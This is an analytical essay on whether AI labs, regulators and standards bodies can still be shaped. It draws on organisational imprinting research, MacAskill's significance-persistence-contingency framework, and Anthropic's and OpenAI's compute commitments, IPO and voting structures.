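# Has the formative window for AI institutions already closed?

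## What is a formative window, and how would one tell that it had closed?

A formative window is the period in which people can still set an institution's lasting features with little effort. For example, a club's founders might settle its rules in an evening, and its members might still be working around those rules forty years later. The idea matters in AI governance because people who want to make AI safer have limited money, staff and political goodwill, and have to decide which institutions to spend them on.

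Two claims about that choice are in dispute. The first is that nobody can now do much to shape the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have thousands of staff, very large capital commitments and close ties to governments, and on this view their character is now fixed. The second is that influence has moved to bodies that are still taking shape. People usually make both claims together, but either could be true without the other. The labs might be closed to influence and the new bodies too weak to matter, or the labs might still be fairly open while a new regulator offers even more influence for the same effort.

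The question concerns four kinds of institution. The labs decide what to train, how quickly, and with what precautions. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, turn statutes into duties and can act against a company that ignores them. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical documents specifying how to test a system or manage a risk, and legislators often rely on these instead of writing the details themselves. International bodies, including UN panels and the network of national AI safety institutes, collect evidence and coordinate governments, but mostly cannot compel them.

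The belief that early choices stick already guides official advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) told the state's governor that early design and governance choices can create lasting path dependencies, citing the foundation of the internet as an example. It also advised lawmakers to keep regulatory thresholds easy to revise, given the pace of change. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because a rule that is easy to revise is also easy for a later legislature to severely weaken, so the benefits of getting it right early may not last.

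### Why early choices last

Scholars of organisations have several easily confused accounts of why early choices last. Imprinting is the closest to the idea of a formative window. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013), in *Imprinting*, define it by three parts. An organisation goes through a short sensitive period, a time of transition when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it takes on features of its surroundings, and it keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a good deal. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells a fitting example from the philosopher William MacAskill. ScotsCare, a charity for Scots in London, dates from a time when Scots there were poor and faced discrimination. That time has passed, but the charity still serves Scots in London.

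Marquis and Tilcsik argue that a merger, a near-bankruptcy, a change of legal form or a sudden move into a new market can open a new sensitive period after founding. The case that the labs' window has closed rests largely on their age and size, but on this definition neither is enough to show that it has. A lab could have had one sensitive period in its first two years and another when it took its first very large investment, and it could have a third ahead of it. Decades of studies have examined how long imprints last in real firms.

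Path dependence is the narrowing of later options by earlier choices that become hard to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. As more typists learned it and manufacturers built it, new typists had more reason to learn it too. This process requires only switching costs that grow with use, not a receptive period or a resemblance to the founding environment. Varol (2016) argues that starting points influence later choices even where switching looks easy. Countries whose constitutions have low thresholds for amendment still tend to keep the provisions they began with, often only because they began with them.

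Structural inertia is the tendency of an organisation to change more slowly than its surroundings, and scholars usually expect it to grow with age and size. A family restaurant can change its menu in an afternoon, but a chain with two thousand branches has to find suppliers, retrain cooks and reprint everything, and its customers may want something else by the time it has finished. Because inertia is relative to the surroundings, a frontier lab may reorganise itself every six months and still be inert if the technology and its dangers change faster.

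A critical juncture is a short period in which choices matter far more than usual because ordinary constraints no longer apply. A town whose centre has burned down can redraw its streets, which it could not do before the fire and will not be able to do once the shops are rebuilt. The term describes the period but does not explain why the result lasts.

How to respond to a lab whose window looks closed depends on which of these accounts is right. If the problem is path dependence, it makes sense to look for ways to make switching easier, perhaps by getting all the competitors to switch together. If the problem is inertia that comes with size, it may make sense to be patient or to break the company up. If sensitive periods or critical junctures are what matter, it makes sense to have a proposal ready and wait for the next upheaval.

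### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that history often shows "early plasticity, later rigidity", a pattern he has since explored further under the name of persistent path dependence. Plasticity is how easily people can change an institution's rules, structure or norms at a given time. MacAskill compares it to molten glass, which a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools.

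The US Constitution is the book's example on the scale of a single institution. Its drafters wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years. In the past half-century they have amended it once, almost by accident. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, James Madison proposed that amendment in 1789, but too few states ratified it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate in Texas, noticed that Congress had never set a deadline and argued in a term paper that the states could still ratify it. He then wrote to senators until one took up the cause, and by 1992 enough states had ratified the Twenty-Seventh Amendment.

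The count of amendments is right, but a falling rate of change does not by itself show that change has become harder. A country can adopt a guarantee of free speech only once, and reformers tend to take the easy cases first. Showing rigidity requires evidence that people want changes and cannot get them, and there is some for the United States. Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026) reports nearly 10,000 petitions since 1789 and only 27 amendments, one of the lowest rates in the world. It also describes how formal amendment has alternated with Supreme Court interpretation as a way of revising the document. The Constitution has therefore been very hard to change by amendment but fairly easy to change through interpretation, which a count of amendments does not capture.

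Age also explains less than the pattern suggests. Woodward-Burns, in *American Reconstitution*, counts 17 amendments to the federal constitution since 1791 and about 6,000 to the states' nearly 150 constitutions, or roughly 40 each. Some of those state constitutions are as old as the federal one. Scholars have attributed the difference to easier amendment rules in the states, constitutional culture and the federal courts' ability to postpone revision. Woodward-Burns adds that a national party under threat tends to defer divisive constitutional questions, which the paper calls constitutional devolution. This is uncomfortably close to the second claim about AI, since pressure for change that one institution resists can shift to another.

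Political scientists disagree on how to measure a constitution's rigidity. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* measures it by the formal barriers to amendment, since each extra veto player (a person or body whose consent a change requires) and each higher majority makes amendment harder and rarer. Some scholars it discusses hold that culture governs how often amendments happen. Others would count amendments, because the rate reflects both formal barriers and habits. Both measures are useful for a company because they can give different results. For example, a chief executive may need nobody's consent to rewrite a policy but still never do it.

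A closed window can reopen, though often through events that nobody would choose, such as war. The three amendments that followed the Civil War made fundamental changes more than seventy years after the founding, and later gave courts the basis for binding state governments to much of the Bill of Rights. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* reports that wars and changes of regime endanger constitutions, but that good design can extend their lives by decades and perhaps help them survive intense shocks.

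The sharpest criticism of the historical pattern came from the philosopher Eric Schliesser in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no metric of plasticity and little evidence that the present is still easy to shape, and sometimes describes today's world as homogeneous, which suggests the opposite. MacAskill likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when rival philosophies competed before the culture became fixed. Schliesser replies that the same era is also called the Warring States period, and that ideas could compete because no empire was there to stop them. He argues that a division of power kept the culture open, and that MacAskill says little about the institutions that produce or protect one. He also notes that technology, which MacAskill treats as the cause of value lock-in, can increase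 the variety of ideas, as writing did.

MacAskill concedes part of this in the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, where he says that a full account of how to improve the long term would include changes to political institutions. The missing metric is also a much bigger problem for a claim about a whole civilisation than for one about a company, because anyone can list a company's published rules, date each change, and record who tried to change them and failed. The claim about the labs can therefore be judged separately from the claim about civilisation.

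Schliesser's point about divided power still applies, though, and is a reason not to judge whether the window has closed by an institution's age. A lab may stay open to change because investors, staff, rivals and governments pull it in different directions, and lose that openness when one of them wins, whether it is three years old or thirty. Schliesser also asks who gave anyone the authority to fix values for later generations, and observes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest. The question of authority applies on a smaller scale to anyone hoping to set a young regulator's habits permanently, and is a reason to care more about how the regulator will revise its rules than about which rules it starts with.

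### What a lasting change is worth

Even if an institution is easy to change, the change may not be worth making. MacAskill judges this by three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts once brought about. Contingency is the extent to which it would not have happened anyway. He describes the extinction of the glyptodonts, armoured mammals the size of a small car, as extremely persistent but probably not very contingent, since if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them. The novel *Jane Eyre* is about as contingent as anything can be. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* illustrates persistence by comparing a city that pays for snow sculptures with one that pays for stone ones.

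MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this into symbols. Let T be how long some feature of the world lasts given an event, ΔT the extra time that is due to the event, and ΔV the extra value. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value the event added. In the worked example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it is present only in the second and third, and with the event it is present in all four. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. The product is 9, which equals the sum of the values in the two extra periods.

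Persistence times contingency equals ΔT, the added time, so a campaign can do more good by hastening a rule that was coming anyway than by winning one that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a campaign persuades a lab to adopt a safety rule that lasts ten years, but a law would have forced the same rule on the lab two years later. Persistence is 10 years, contingency is 0.2, and the campaign has added two years. A second campaign wins a rule that no one else would have proposed, but the lab drops it after a year. Persistence is 1 year, contingency is 1, and the campaign has added one year. If each year of either rule is worth the same, the first campaign did twice as much good.

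MacAskill and colleagues note that their definitions work best when an event mainly makes something last longer, without changing its value in the years when it would have existed anyway. They also note that, under uncertainty, one cannot estimate an average for each factor and multiply the averages, because the expectation of a product usually differs from the product of the expectations. They give a variant with a fourth factor, the probability that the feature comes to exist. That variant suits institutions better, since most attempts to change a company or a treaty text fail.

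The three factors measure the value of a change but not the effort it takes. Plasticity enters through a separate term, the progress that one more unit of work produces. Combining this term with the three factors gives leverage, the expected lasting effect of a given amount of effort spent on an institution. (MacAskill and colleagues use "leverage" more narrowly, for how much easier progress is at the current margin than on average over the whole problem.) A body with no staff and no rules may be very plastic and still offer poor leverage if its decisions have little effect.

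### Five things that can close separately

Any one part of a lab can become fixed while the others still change, so asking whether "the labs" have closed is too coarse. The parts are its legal structure (its owners, its board and the documents that bind them), its strategy and pace (what it builds and how fast), the safety rules it writes for itself, its staff culture (what employees treat as normal and feel able to say), and its outside obligations (including debts, supply contracts, laws and undertakings to governments). A part is open when a modest effort produces a change that holds, and closed when people who try to change it fail, succeed only with great effort or sacrifice, or see the change soon reversed.

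| | Evidence that it is closed | Evidence that it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | Courts, investors or the board defeat attempts to alter it, or contracts make altering it ruinous | Directors, courts or officials have altered it recently, and the new form has survived a dispute |
| Strategy and pace | Leaders say they want to slow down or change direction and do not, or a delay ends as soon as a rival releases something | The company gives up or postpones a profitable product for other reasons and stays with the decision |
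| Safety rules | Proposals to tighten them go nowhere, or the company drops a rule the first time it costs money | Criticism or new evidence leads to a stricter rule, and the company later obeys it at a cost |
| Staff culture | Objectors leave, those who remain stop objecting, and newcomers adopt the existing habits | Objections from staff change decisions, or new people change what the rest treat as normal |
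| Outside obligations | Long contracts and debts leave no room for new duties, or governments waive the duties they impose | Governments or customers add duties and the company complies, or old terms come up for renegotiation |

Some of these are easier to interpret than others. Legal changes are documented but rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the window has closed. Safety rules are the easiest to misread, even though they are often public, because a company can change how it applies a rule without changing the wording, as American judges have done with the Constitution. Strategic decisions are hard to interpret without knowing the motive. If a company delays a product because it does not work, the delay is not evidence of whether the company is still open to change. Culture is hard to observe from outside, and growth makes it harder to interpret. If a company doubles its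 headcount in a year and nobody leaves, half the staff have been there for less than a year. That could begin a new sensitive period, or it could dilute the founders' scruples.

A fixed outside obligation can make other parts of an institution either more fixed or more open. A large debt due on a set date narrows a company's choice of strategy. A statute that gives a regulator the right to inspect the company's models is just as binding, but it gives outsiders access they did not have before.

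Two cautions apply to every row of the table. First, if nobody has tried to change a company's board, the fact that it has not changed is no evidence that it is closed to change, so a list of failed attempts is better evidence than a list of things that stayed the same. Second, an institution can be open to some groups and closed to others. A restructuring that investors demanded shows that the legal structure is open to investors, but it may show the opposite about employees or the public, if they opposed it and lost. A lab can be easy for three executives to change and very hard for anyone else, and people who say that the window has closed may mean only that it has closed to them.

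### When easy change is a bad sign

Frequent change is the most ambiguous evidence. A company that has rewritten its safety policy four times in three years has shown that it can change the policy, but also that a version lasts about nine months, and whoever wins the fifth rewrite should expect much the same. American law includes both changes that are easy to make and undo and changes that are hard to make and undo. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023 with one signature, and by June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were describing it as rescinded. A constitutional amendment usually takes years of work, and Americans have repealed only one of the 27 they have adopted, Prohibition.

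The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a campaign has a chance p of getting a lab to adopt a rule, and the lab then has a chance q of dropping the rule in any given year. Once adopted, the rule lasts 1/q years on average, so the campaign can expect p/q years of the rule. That is one year at a very pliable lab, where p and q are both one half, and also one year at a very rigid lab, where both are one in twenty. The pliable lab feels far more rewarding to work on because campaigners win ten times as often, but on these assumptions a campaign there produces no more years of the rule on average.

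Leverage comes from a gap between the two numbers. If p is one half and q is one in twenty, the same campaign yields an expected ten years. A formative window in the full sense requires change to be easy now and hard later, so an institution that always stays easy to change does not have one. The gap can arise as an institution ages, as in MacAskill's picture, but people can also create it by writing a promise into a contract or statute, or by giving someone outside the company standing to sue when it breaks the promise. The evidence to look for in a lab or regulator is therefore how long each change lasted, and whether changes that tightened a rule lasted as long as those that loosened it.

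## What does research on other organisations show about how long early choices last?

Much of this research goes back to 1965, when the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations carry features of the period in which their type first arose. His claim concerned types of organisation more than individual ones. If it holds for AI, the frontier labs share features that date from when people first built companies of this kind, and comparing the labs with one another will not reveal those features. A lab founded next year could acquire them too by copying the others. Later researchers have mostly followed individual organisations to see whether those that began under different conditions, or under people with different ideas, still differ years later.

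### Why survivors might be the ones that did not change

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favours organisations that change little. Customers, investors and staff want an organisation to do the same thing reliably and to account for how it did it. Standard routines make that possible, but they also make the organisation hard to change. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) summarise the argument in steps. Standard routines make a structure easy to reproduce from day to day, which produces inertia. Inertia makes attempts at fundamental change rarer, and each attempt raises the risk of failure. Age and size add to the inertia. Pressure to be accountable is especially strong where a product carries significant risk. In medicine, for example, people may care more that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures than that the patient recovers completely.

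The theory applies to an organisation's core. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) lists the four features that Hannan and Freeman thought hardest to alter: mission, form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. For example, a university changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training.

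The theory allows for fundamental change but predicts that it is dangerous, so the organisations that survive will mostly be those that avoided it. A population of old organisations could therefore look rigid even if none of them had become more rigid with age. Hannan and colleagues cite thirteen tests of the theory, on subjects including hospitals, wineries, airlines, radio stations and bicycle designs, and report that most of the researchers, though not all, took their results to support it.

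Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), one of the thirteen, followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A change immediately raised both a newspaper's risk of failure, as Hannan and Freeman would expect, and its chance of making another change of the same type. Both effects faded with time. Some of the repeated changes may reflect owners who were inclined to make several close together anyway. Still, the date of an organisation's last major change may be a better guide to how readily it will change again than the date of its founding.

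### Half of the young firms changed, and paid for it

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994, comes closest to measuring how long founders' choices last in young technology firms. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports on the first 100 firms, and *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) gives the full design. The researchers approached 376 Silicon Valley firms, and 173 agreed to take part. Nearly all of the firms approached were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The typical firm was six years old.

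The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same about the present. Two of them separately coded the answers on three points: why employees would stay, how the firm would choose them, and how it would control their work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five were common and coherent enough to become named models. The table covers the 156 firms for which Hannan and colleagues had both interviews.

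| Founder's model | Why staff stay | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Firms that began with it | Firms that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit in | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
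| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for the task | The boss's direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

By this count, 94 firms, or 60 per cent, kept their founder's model. That measure is generous, because 48 of the 94 fitted none of the five models on either occasion and may still have changed in between. On the stricter measure, 75 firms, just under half, had changed at least one of the three elements. The most common move was towards bureaucracy, which grew from 8 firms to 26.

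Among the firms that supplied usable figures on staff turnover, Baron and colleagues found that 57 per cent of those still led by a founder had kept all three elements, compared with 23 per cent of those led by someone else. Some of the apparent persistence of early choices is therefore due to the founder still being in charge. The better evidence for imprinting is that the founder's original model predicted how heavily managed a firm was years later, while the current chief executive's model did not.

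Staff turnover was higher in firms that had changed their model. Baron and colleagues had figures for 101 firms between 1991 and 1995, with average turnover of 13 per cent a year. Because a few firms had very high turnover, they modelled its square root. They reported that turnover was 3.9 percentage points higher in a firm that had changed all three elements of its model than in one that had changed none, but they got this figure by squaring the difference between two square roots. Squaring each root before subtracting gives turnover of about 21 per cent with all three changes and 7 per cent with none, a gap of 14 points. The effect of each change was about a fifth smaller after they allowed for age, size, industry, leadership and the particular models involved.

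The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, and higher turnover was associated with slower revenue growth. With differences in turnover of this size, a company that changes its model can soon lose most of the people who remember the old one. If 13 per cent of staff leave each year, 57 per cent of the original group remain after four years, but if 26 per cent leave, fewer than 30 per cent remain.

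Baron and colleagues could not tell when a firm had changed its model, so the departures might have come first and prompted the change. Hannan and colleagues reduced this problem by following the firms until June 2001 and counting only what happened after selecting them. Of the 154 firms analysed, 28 failed, meaning they closed, vanished or sold themselves in a very poor state. Firms that had changed their model failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms that had not. This estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed, and the reported statistics are compatible with anything from 1.2 to 9 times the rate. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference if the employment model stayed the same.

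Changing the model did not affect a firm's chance of going public. Among the 42 firms that did go public after joining the study, the market value of those that had changed their model without hiring an outside chief executive grew about 5 per cent a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues also looked for particular changes that had helped firms. They found no consistent benefit across their tests, except an apparent one for firms that dropped the star model before going public.

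Founders' choices were not fixed in these firms, since about half had changed something basic by the time they were about six years old. But changing was expensive, so a company that is able to change may still refuse when outsiders ask it to, because its managers would bear the cost for the sake of someone else's aims.

### An early habit can find a new use

Founders choose their model, and those who choose a particular one may also run their firms differently in other ways. In *Acquisitions as exaptation*, Marquis and Huang (2010) studied conditions that founders mostly did not choose, including state banking law. According to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong, American banks could do business only in their home state until 1978. Some states let them open branches, others limited them to a single office, and others allowed a hybrid. Deregulation then let banks buy banks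 in other states.

Marquis and Huang found that branching policy, modernisation and political culture at the time of a bank's founding influenced how well it learned to manage scattered branches. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier version of the work, Marquis predicted that banks that grew up coordinating several offices would be more likely to expand by acquisition, because running a newly bought bank in another state is a lot like running a distant branch. This would be an example of what biologists call "exaptation", in which a trait that arose for one use later serves another.

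This evidence is ambiguous, because a bank confined to its home state could operate under the same branching rules for decades. Its skill may have come from that long practice rather than from a short receptive period at the start. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to shape a young institution. The legislators who wrote the branching laws were not trying to decide which banks would later buy up the others, so an early choice can have lasting effects that the people who made it neither intended nor could have predicted.

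### Imprints acquired after founding

Marquis and Tilcsik's definition allows for imprints to form after founding, and some researchers have looked for these inside single organisations. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Its members kept reinforcing the founders' imprint from below, while new leaders reworked it and added new elements. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a sedimented imprint, with later layers on top of the first. The original imprint lasted, but its function and expression changed.

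That last finding is relevant to any organisation with a public mission, because a mission statement, like a safety rule, can keep its wording while staff come to use it to justify different things.

The longest case is the German optics firm Zeiss, which *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) traces through company archives from 1846 to 1990. The founder, Carl Zeiss, insisted on precision from the start, and once took a hammer to a worker's poorly made microscope stands and fired him. Zeiss also wanted to design lenses by calculation instead of trial and error, but the science did not yet exist. Ernst Abbe, a physicist who joined in 1866, developed it by 1872, then reorganised the firm around it as the workforce grew from fewer than 40 to more than 350 by 1889. The firm's second major imprint therefore began about twenty years after its founding.

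Becker identifies four ways in which Zeiss and Abbe made their habits outlast them. They made early decisions about jobs, departments, hiring and products. They taught people directly, and Abbe questioned one new employee for two hours every day for two years. Later managers took Abbe as a model. Abbe also wrote formal rules. In 1891 he transferred ownership to a foundation. Its statutes, 122 paragraphs long, required a scientific expert on the management board and barred the firm from unrelated businesses. He was largely writing down what the firm had already practised for two decades.

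These habits survived the upheaval that followed the Second World War, when the firm lost its patent documents and technical drawings and the division of Germany split it in two. The American army took 77 of its most important staff west, where they started a new company. Managers in both halves set up calculation, development and measurement departments on the old pattern. It is hard to separate the organisation's influence from that of its staff, since the people who rebuilt the old structure in the west had worked in it.

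Becker picked Zeiss partly because its features had lasted unusually long, so the case shows how an imprint can last but not how often one does. Abbe also began his work when Zeiss was still a workshop. We can't tell from Zeiss or the social venture whether someone could imprint a company that already had several thousand employees.

Limited evidence suggests that outside pressure can also alter an imprint. *Rewriting the Imprint* (2026) argues that the #MeToo movement led chief executives from male-dominated cultures to increase gender equality in their companies' leadership. The imprint in that case belonged to the executives, so the effect of changing it may not outlast their tenure.

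### Why these studies probably overstate persistence

Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015), in *What's Past Is Prologue*, reviewed 119 studies of imprinting, but that number is a misleading guide to the strength of the evidence. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, complain that researchers have tended to assume imprinting instead of explaining it. Some look back from the present to a simplified account of the founding and skip the years between, when people may have fought over the founders' ideas, reinterpreted them or dropped them. This method also misses early choices that didn't last, because a researcher who traces a company's surviving trait back to its founder will not come across the founder's other habits that vanished within a year.

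Firms that failed early are also missing from the data. Suppose that 50 of 100 young firms change their model, and that 30 per cent of those firms fail, against 10 per cent of the rest. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find 35 changed firms and 45 unchanged ones, and will conclude that 56 per cent kept their model when the true figure is 50 per cent. The Stanford researchers counted failures only after they had selected their firms, so their estimate of persistence could have this bias, though not necessarily a large one.

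Researchers also find structure much easier to measure than values, because they can count branches, departments and how often a newspaper appears. The Stanford interviews got closer to culture than most work of this kind, but they recorded what founders remembered intending, often years later. The researchers classified doubtful answers as the engineering model by default. None of this measures whether a company would still give up revenue for a principle, which is what people usually want to know about a lab's founding commitments.

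The Stanford firms in the turnover analysis were also much smaller than a ten-year-old AI lab. The median firm had about 40 employees at the start of a year, and the largest had about 1,660. The firms were four and a half years old on average and the oldest was just under 14, so the lab's age is within their range, but few of them can have grown nearly as fast.

It is unclear whether growth makes a company's early choices last longer. Inertia theory predicts that bigger companies change less. But Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that growth creates tension, because bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company scales up, and moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. He added that firms sometimes tightened control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Very fast growth could therefore erode a founding culture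 before the company became large enough for inertia to preserve it.

### What base rate the evidence supports

If just under half of the firms in the Stanford data changed some element of their employment model in about six years, and the risk was the same every year, then about one firm in ten changed each year. By this rough calculation, a founding model would last between nine and ten years on average. The one-in-ten rate corresponds to q, the annual chance of losing a rule in the earlier comparison of pliable and rigid labs, and falls between the two values used there.

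The number describes how small technology firms managed their staff in the 1990s. These studies give no comparable rate for the legal structure, strategy or safety rules of a company with thousands of employees, or for regulators and standards bodies, which are more like the self-regulators of the nuclear and financial industries. The studies also do not identify an age at which a window closes. Half the Stanford firms had changed something basic by about age six, and Zeiss adopted one of its most durable features when it was twenty years old.

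A reasonable starting guess, then, is that a lab's employment culture has even odds of changing in some basic way in the next six or seven years, with a wide margin of error in both directions. The odds should be lower while a founder still runs the company, and higher after a recent change of leader or other upheaval. For other aspects of the lab, its own record is better evidence than any average from this literature.

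## How fixed have the frontier labs become?

Size alone fixes only some of what a frontier lab does. A long lease on a data centre makes it expensive to slow down, but hardly affects whether outsiders may test a model before release. Founders who hold a controlling share can keep investors from taking over, and can also change policies quickly.

### Thousands of staff, many of them new

Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an anonymous page whose figure is best treated as approximate. That is three times as many as the largest firm in the Stanford turnover data. Seven people founded the company in 2021, so its staff doubled more than nine times in about five and a half years, or once every seven months on average. Growth has presumably slowed, but many of the staff are probably still newcomers.

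Anthropic also has few employees for its revenue. Mentat notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when it passed $30 billion in revenue, so Anthropic earned about six times as much per employee at a similar level of revenue. Its leaders have fewer departments to persuade, so they should find it easier to change direction than those of an older company with the same revenue.

A large staff entrenches habits that nobody formally decides on, such as what counts as a finished safety test, or how much evidence a worried engineer needs before a manager will delay a launch. A chief executive can replace a policy document in a day, but thousands of people then have to work differently. Headcount is a poorer guide to how fixed Google DeepMind is, because it is a division of Alphabet, and anyone who wants it to release models more slowly has to persuade Alphabet's executives.

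### How computing contracts set the pace

Financial commitments bind the labs more tightly. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because the first covers only leases, and a lab can also commit to buying cloud services for years ahead.

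Such a contract affects pace because the lab generally owes the money whether or not it needs the computing, even for a year in which it trains nothing new. The lab signs years in advance, since the supplier may have to build the data centre first, and bases the amount on the revenue it hopes to have by then. It has to make each payment from savings, new investment or revenue from customers. Savings run out and investors want to see growth, so eventually the money has to come from customers, who will pay only for models about as good as a rival's.

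Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carries a headline about one of its contracts, a seven-year, $11.6 billion deal with the cloud company Akamai. If the whole $800 billion were also spread evenly over seven years, Anthropic would owe roughly $114 billion a year, $47 billion more than its current annualized revenue. If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third, its annualized revenue would pass that amount within two quarters.

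If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to use its savings. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the IPO, which raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Even if all of that went to the company, it would cover the gap for about four and a half years, and only if current revenue paid for nothing except computing. On these assumptions, Anthropic could afford to pause for some months if its customers stayed, but not to stop growing for long.

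Anthropic's stated plans fit this picture. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the company's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. It will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry, but it will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to that of its own staff. Mowshowitz also thinks the document understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Companies write these statements for investors, with lawyers' help, so the statements are more reliable evidence of what a company will promise than of what it might do.

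Embedded evaluators, better security, incident reports and protection for staff who raise concerns all cost a lab very little compared with its computing bill, and nothing in a lease prevents a lab from adopting them. A lease does conflict with rules that hold back a finished model or turn away a large group of paying customers. It also leaves open how the lab uses the computers, so the lab could use them for safety research or to serve its existing models, as long as it could still pay.

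Some contracts are less binding than their totals suggest. Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI, a competitor owned by SpaceX, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). PitchBook estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which is less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's cash before its flotation. The clause makes it easy for Anthropic to cut back, but it also lets xAI withdraw the capacity.

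OpenAI depends more on investors. Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that it spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, and took in $13 billion. It then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would cover the gap between spending and revenue for nearly six years at the 2025 rate, but OpenAI's losses have since widened. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the upcoming IPO to staff as "another fundraise". Each round gives new investors a chance to ask for changes, but OpenAI's need for capital also makes it harder for anyone else to slow it down.

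### What each Anthropic share can do

Anthropic's flotation could have given outsiders the same kind of influence, but its founders arranged the shares to prevent that. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Buyers got a stake in the profits but very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes.

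| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters and the remaining directors, with 50.1 per cent of the votes | No |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | The same matters as Class F, with the other 49.9 per cent | Yes |
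| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them through its Class T share, and other shareholders have no vote on those. The other three are filled by a general vote. If the founders agree, their Class F share decides that vote, because it always carries 50.1 per cent however many new shares the company issues. It also decides ordinary shareholder proposals. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, according to figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the founders have a majority of the general votes with about a tenth of the equity, and they have pledged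 to give away 80 per cent of that equity.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Even then, the board would not be easy to capture. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

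Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose and the people the company affects against shareholders' profits. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that this form allows directors to put the public first but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability through trustees who have no financial interest in the company.

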